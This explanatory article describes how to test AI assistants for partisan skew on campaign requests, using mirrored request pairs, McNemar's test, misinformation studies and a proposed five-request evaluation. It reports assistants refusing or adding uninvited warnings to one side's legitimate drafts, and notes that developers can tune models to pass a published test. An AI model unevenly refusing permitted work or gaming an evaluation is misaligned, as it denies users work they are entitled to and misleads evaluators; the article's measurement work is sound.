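When the researchers told models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and trusted them more. Those answers used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often. Such wording suits an answer about the death penalty but would be a defect in a campaign speech.

Perceptions can also be wrong. Hall told Harrison that an accurate answer may not seem neutral, and vice versa. Readers usually prefer speeches they agree with, so a panel with more Democrats than Republicans could make a fair assistant look biased. But perceptions can help show whether supporters of a cause recognise their own argument in the assistant's version, which a rubric measures badly.

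None of these evaluations covers the five requests from the bus campaigns. Anthropic's persuasive essays come closest, since they resemble the speech in (a). Anthropic's separate set of 600 election prompts includes requests for campaign material, but it pairs harmful requests with legitimate ones instead of pairing left with right. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) similarly criticizes research on political bias for often testing models with questionnaires designed for people instead of the tasks practitioners bring to them.

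### A refusal gap in 400 pairs

Suppose a developer writes 400 mirrored pairs of campaign requests and gets these results:

| | Helps the right | Refuses the right |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps the left** | 308 | 34 |
| **Refuses the left** | 18 | 40 |

The assistant refuses 58 requests from the left (14.5%) and 74 from the right (18.5%), a gap of 4 points. The developer can check whether chance could explain the gap with McNemar's test, which uses only the 52 pairs in which the assistant refused one request and not the other. If the political side made no difference, which request was refused in each of these pairs would be like a coin toss, so the assistant would refuse the left's request in about 26 pairs and the right's in about 26.

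McNemar's statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum: (34 − 18)² / (34 + 18) = 4.9. If the assistant were fair, chance would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so the result is reasonable evidence of a skew. The standard error of the gap is √(52 − 16²/400) / 400, or 1.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 7.5 points. The true gap could be trivial or nearly twice the measured 4 points.

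Pairing the requests makes the test more sensitive. If the developer treated the two sides as separate samples of 400, the interval would run from about −1 to 9 points and include zero. But the calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 400 pairs covered only 40 ballot measures, with ten wordings for each, the assistant would tend to respond the same way to all ten, and the true uncertainty would be larger.

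Opposite biases on different topics can also cancel out in the overall gap. If an assistant refused only the right-leaning request in 20 pairs on gun control and only the left-leaning request in 20 pairs on policing, its overall gap would be zero. The developer should therefore check the results by topic, although each topic will have few pairs.

The refusal count also leaves out what the assistant wrote when it helped. Suppose that in the 308 pairs where it helped both sides, it added an uninvited warning to only the left's draft 20 times and to only the right's draft 62 times. That gap of nearly 14 percentage points is over three times the refusal gap. One side's drafts could also be weaker. A developer that removed every refusal by telling the assistant to comply more often might leave both problems in place.

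### When one side makes more false claims

An assistant may refuse one side more often in real traffic because the two sides' requests differ. The best evidence for this comes from social media. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 American election. Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing* reports that Trump's supporters were 4.4 times as likely as Biden's to be suspended, but they also shared far more links to untrustworthy news sites. Similar patterns appeared in data from 16 countries. A neutral rule against misinformation could therefore have led to more suspensions on the right.

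The study doesn't prove that Twitter's enforcement was neutral. If one group breaks a rule more often, a biased moderator and a fair one will both punish that group more, and the totals alone can't distinguish them.

The magazine Reason objected that "misinformation" may itself be a partisan label. If fact-checkers lean left, they could mistake conservative opinions for falsehoods, and a rule based on their judgments would repeat the error. Mosleh and colleagues addressed this by having other people rate the news sites. The pattern remained when the raters were politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and even when they were all Republicans.

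Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, tested the objection on X's Community Notes. Any participating user can propose a note saying that a post is misleading, but X publishes it only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Of 218,382 proposed notes in English, 60% were on posts by Republicans. Of the 19,569 notes rated helpful, 70% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats. Democrats accounted for a larger share of posts in a separate sample, so the difference wasn't due to Republicans posting more.

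If biased note-writers had caused the difference, requiring agreement should have reduced it, but the difference grew. Agreement doesn't guarantee truth, because people on both sides can share a mistake. Falsehoods that nobody notices also get no notes. The method works better for claims that people of any politics can check than for forecasts.

These studies counted posts by social media users, so they don't show how often campaigns ask assistants for false claims. They also don't justify treating one side with more suspicion. In the earlier example, 12 of the opponents' 100 mailers contained a false claim. An assistant that distrusted all 100 for that reason would be wrong about 88 of them.

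A developer can investigate an unequal refusal rate by mirroring real requests. It takes a sample of refused requests, removes anything that identifies the customer, and swaps the political sides and the relevant facts. If the assistant refuses the swapped versions just as often, the difference probably came from what people asked for. If it helps with them instead, the political side affected the decision. The developer should run the same check on accepted requests, because the assistant may have been too lenient with one side.

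### Parties and languages outside the United States

Anthropic's test and the 50 pairs from Phan and colleagues deal mainly with American politics. OpenAI began with American English and reports early signs that the same kinds of bias appear elsewhere.

Comparing only two sides works poorly in a country with many parties. Six parties form 15 pairs, and an assistant could treat the two largest equally while writing poor speeches for the other four. A tester can give the same request to all six and compare each party's result with the average of the others. Small or new parties will probably need the closest attention, because models are trained on less text by their supporters. The requests should also come from local disputes. A party can be left-wing on taxes and conservative on religion, and translating an American question about guns would reveal little about how the assistant treats that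 party.

The language of a prompt can affect a model's skew, even within one country. Amayuelas and colleagues asked 11 models in 16 languages to write supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 topics. They then measured where each neutral passage fell between the same model's supporting and opposing passages. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. On public transport, all 11 models differed in the same direction between Portuguese and Chinese. But systematic variation was only 12% of the total, and most of the rest came from differences between individual prompts. They also used only one set of translations, so some of the apparent effect of language may come from the translations' wording.

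A bus campaign that requests its leaflet in English and Spanish could therefore get a different slant in each. A tester should compare both campaigns within each language before comparing languages, since an assistant could be fair in English and unfair in Spanish.

### Political pressure on the tests

Governments also take positions on what counts as neutral. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that bars federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". Roytburg (2025) reports in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* that the order named diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as a threat to reliable AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had also accused Anthropic of promoting liberal ideology.

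The order applies to government purchases, so developers can still sell a left-leaning assistant to anyone else. But large developers want federal contracts, and few would maintain a separate model for the government if they could avoid it. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall points out that the administration's effort included no guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias, or on how to avoid sliding into censorship. A vague standard lets officials treat an answer they dislike as biased.

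OpenAI and Anthropic published their evaluations within four months of the order. The order may not have prompted them, since Anthropic had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024. Still, a company under pressure has an incentive to choose a test on which its own model does well. Anthropic reduced that concern by publishing its prompts and grading instructions, and by reporting that two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was working with three outside groups, including the Foundation for American Innovation, on a broader review of how its models handle political conversations and free expression.

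Developers can train their models to pass a published test, so an outside evaluator could publish its method and some examples but keep most of the requests secret. Its reviewers should include people from several parties, and no government should be able to change the requests after seeing the results.

### A test for requests (a) to (e)

The bus tax can't be the only measure in the test. Its supporters are probably more left-wing than its opponents, so an assistant that preferred arguing for things to arguing against them would appear to favour the left. Amayuelas and colleagues found a preference of this kind. Uneven pairs favoured the "for" side 11.5 times as often as the "against" side. Some of their prompts were odd, since few people would ask for an article opposing "medical services", but the same could happen with ballot measures. Half of the measures should therefore be proposals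 from the right, such as a tax cut.

Each measure should come with two versions of an invented budget or map so that, as in the training examples, each side is right half the time. The tester then sends the five requests for both campaigns:

| Request | What the assistant should do for both sides | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A speech | Write it | Uninvited warnings, and whether each side's own staff would use it |
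| (b) Twenty ads | Write them from sourced claims | Usable versions, distinct arguments and invented facts |
| (c) Tailored versions | Write for renters and retirees; decline to use private inferences | Refusals, and which personal details end up in the text |
| (d) A frightening mailer | Keep a true warning strong; correct a false one | How far it softens true warnings, and how many false ones it misses |
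| (e) 300 invented comments | Refuse and offer a template | Refusals, and how useful the template is |

These answers follow the approach to the five requests set out earlier. Under OpenAI's campaigning restrictions, the assistant should refuse (b) and (c), but the tester would still compare its responses to the two sides.

Campaign workers from each side should judge the drafts written for their own side, because opponents are poor judges of what would please the other side's supporters. One group of reviewers may be harder to please than the other. The tester can allow for this by mixing in speeches by professional writers and comparing the ratings of the two sets of speeches. If conservative reviewers would use 70% of the professional speeches and 50% of the assistant's, while progressive reviewers would use 80% and 75%, the assistant is 20 points below the professionals among conservatives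 and 5 points below among progressives.

With 40 measures and ten wordings of each request, the tester would have 400 pairs for each of the five requests, or 2,000 in total. If the pairs were independent and about as many disagreed as in the earlier example, a tester with 400 pairs would usually detect a refusal gap of five points but would miss a two-point gap about four times in five. Detecting a two-point gap reliably would take about 2,500 pairs, and more if different wordings of a request tend to get the same response.

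The tester should choose the main comparisons in advance. Three measures for each of the five requests would give 15 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, a perfectly fair assistant would have about a 54% chance of failing at least one at the 5% level. The tester can repeat any apparent failure on new measures before reporting it as skew.

Testers should run the test with the consumer product's system prompt and again with one that a campaign vendor might write. Some requests should include an ordinary follow-up, such as "make it punchier", because an assistant might write two good first drafts and then resist improving one of them. Testers should publish the number of failures against each side as well as the overall score, along with some of the failed pairs so that both campaigns can judge them.
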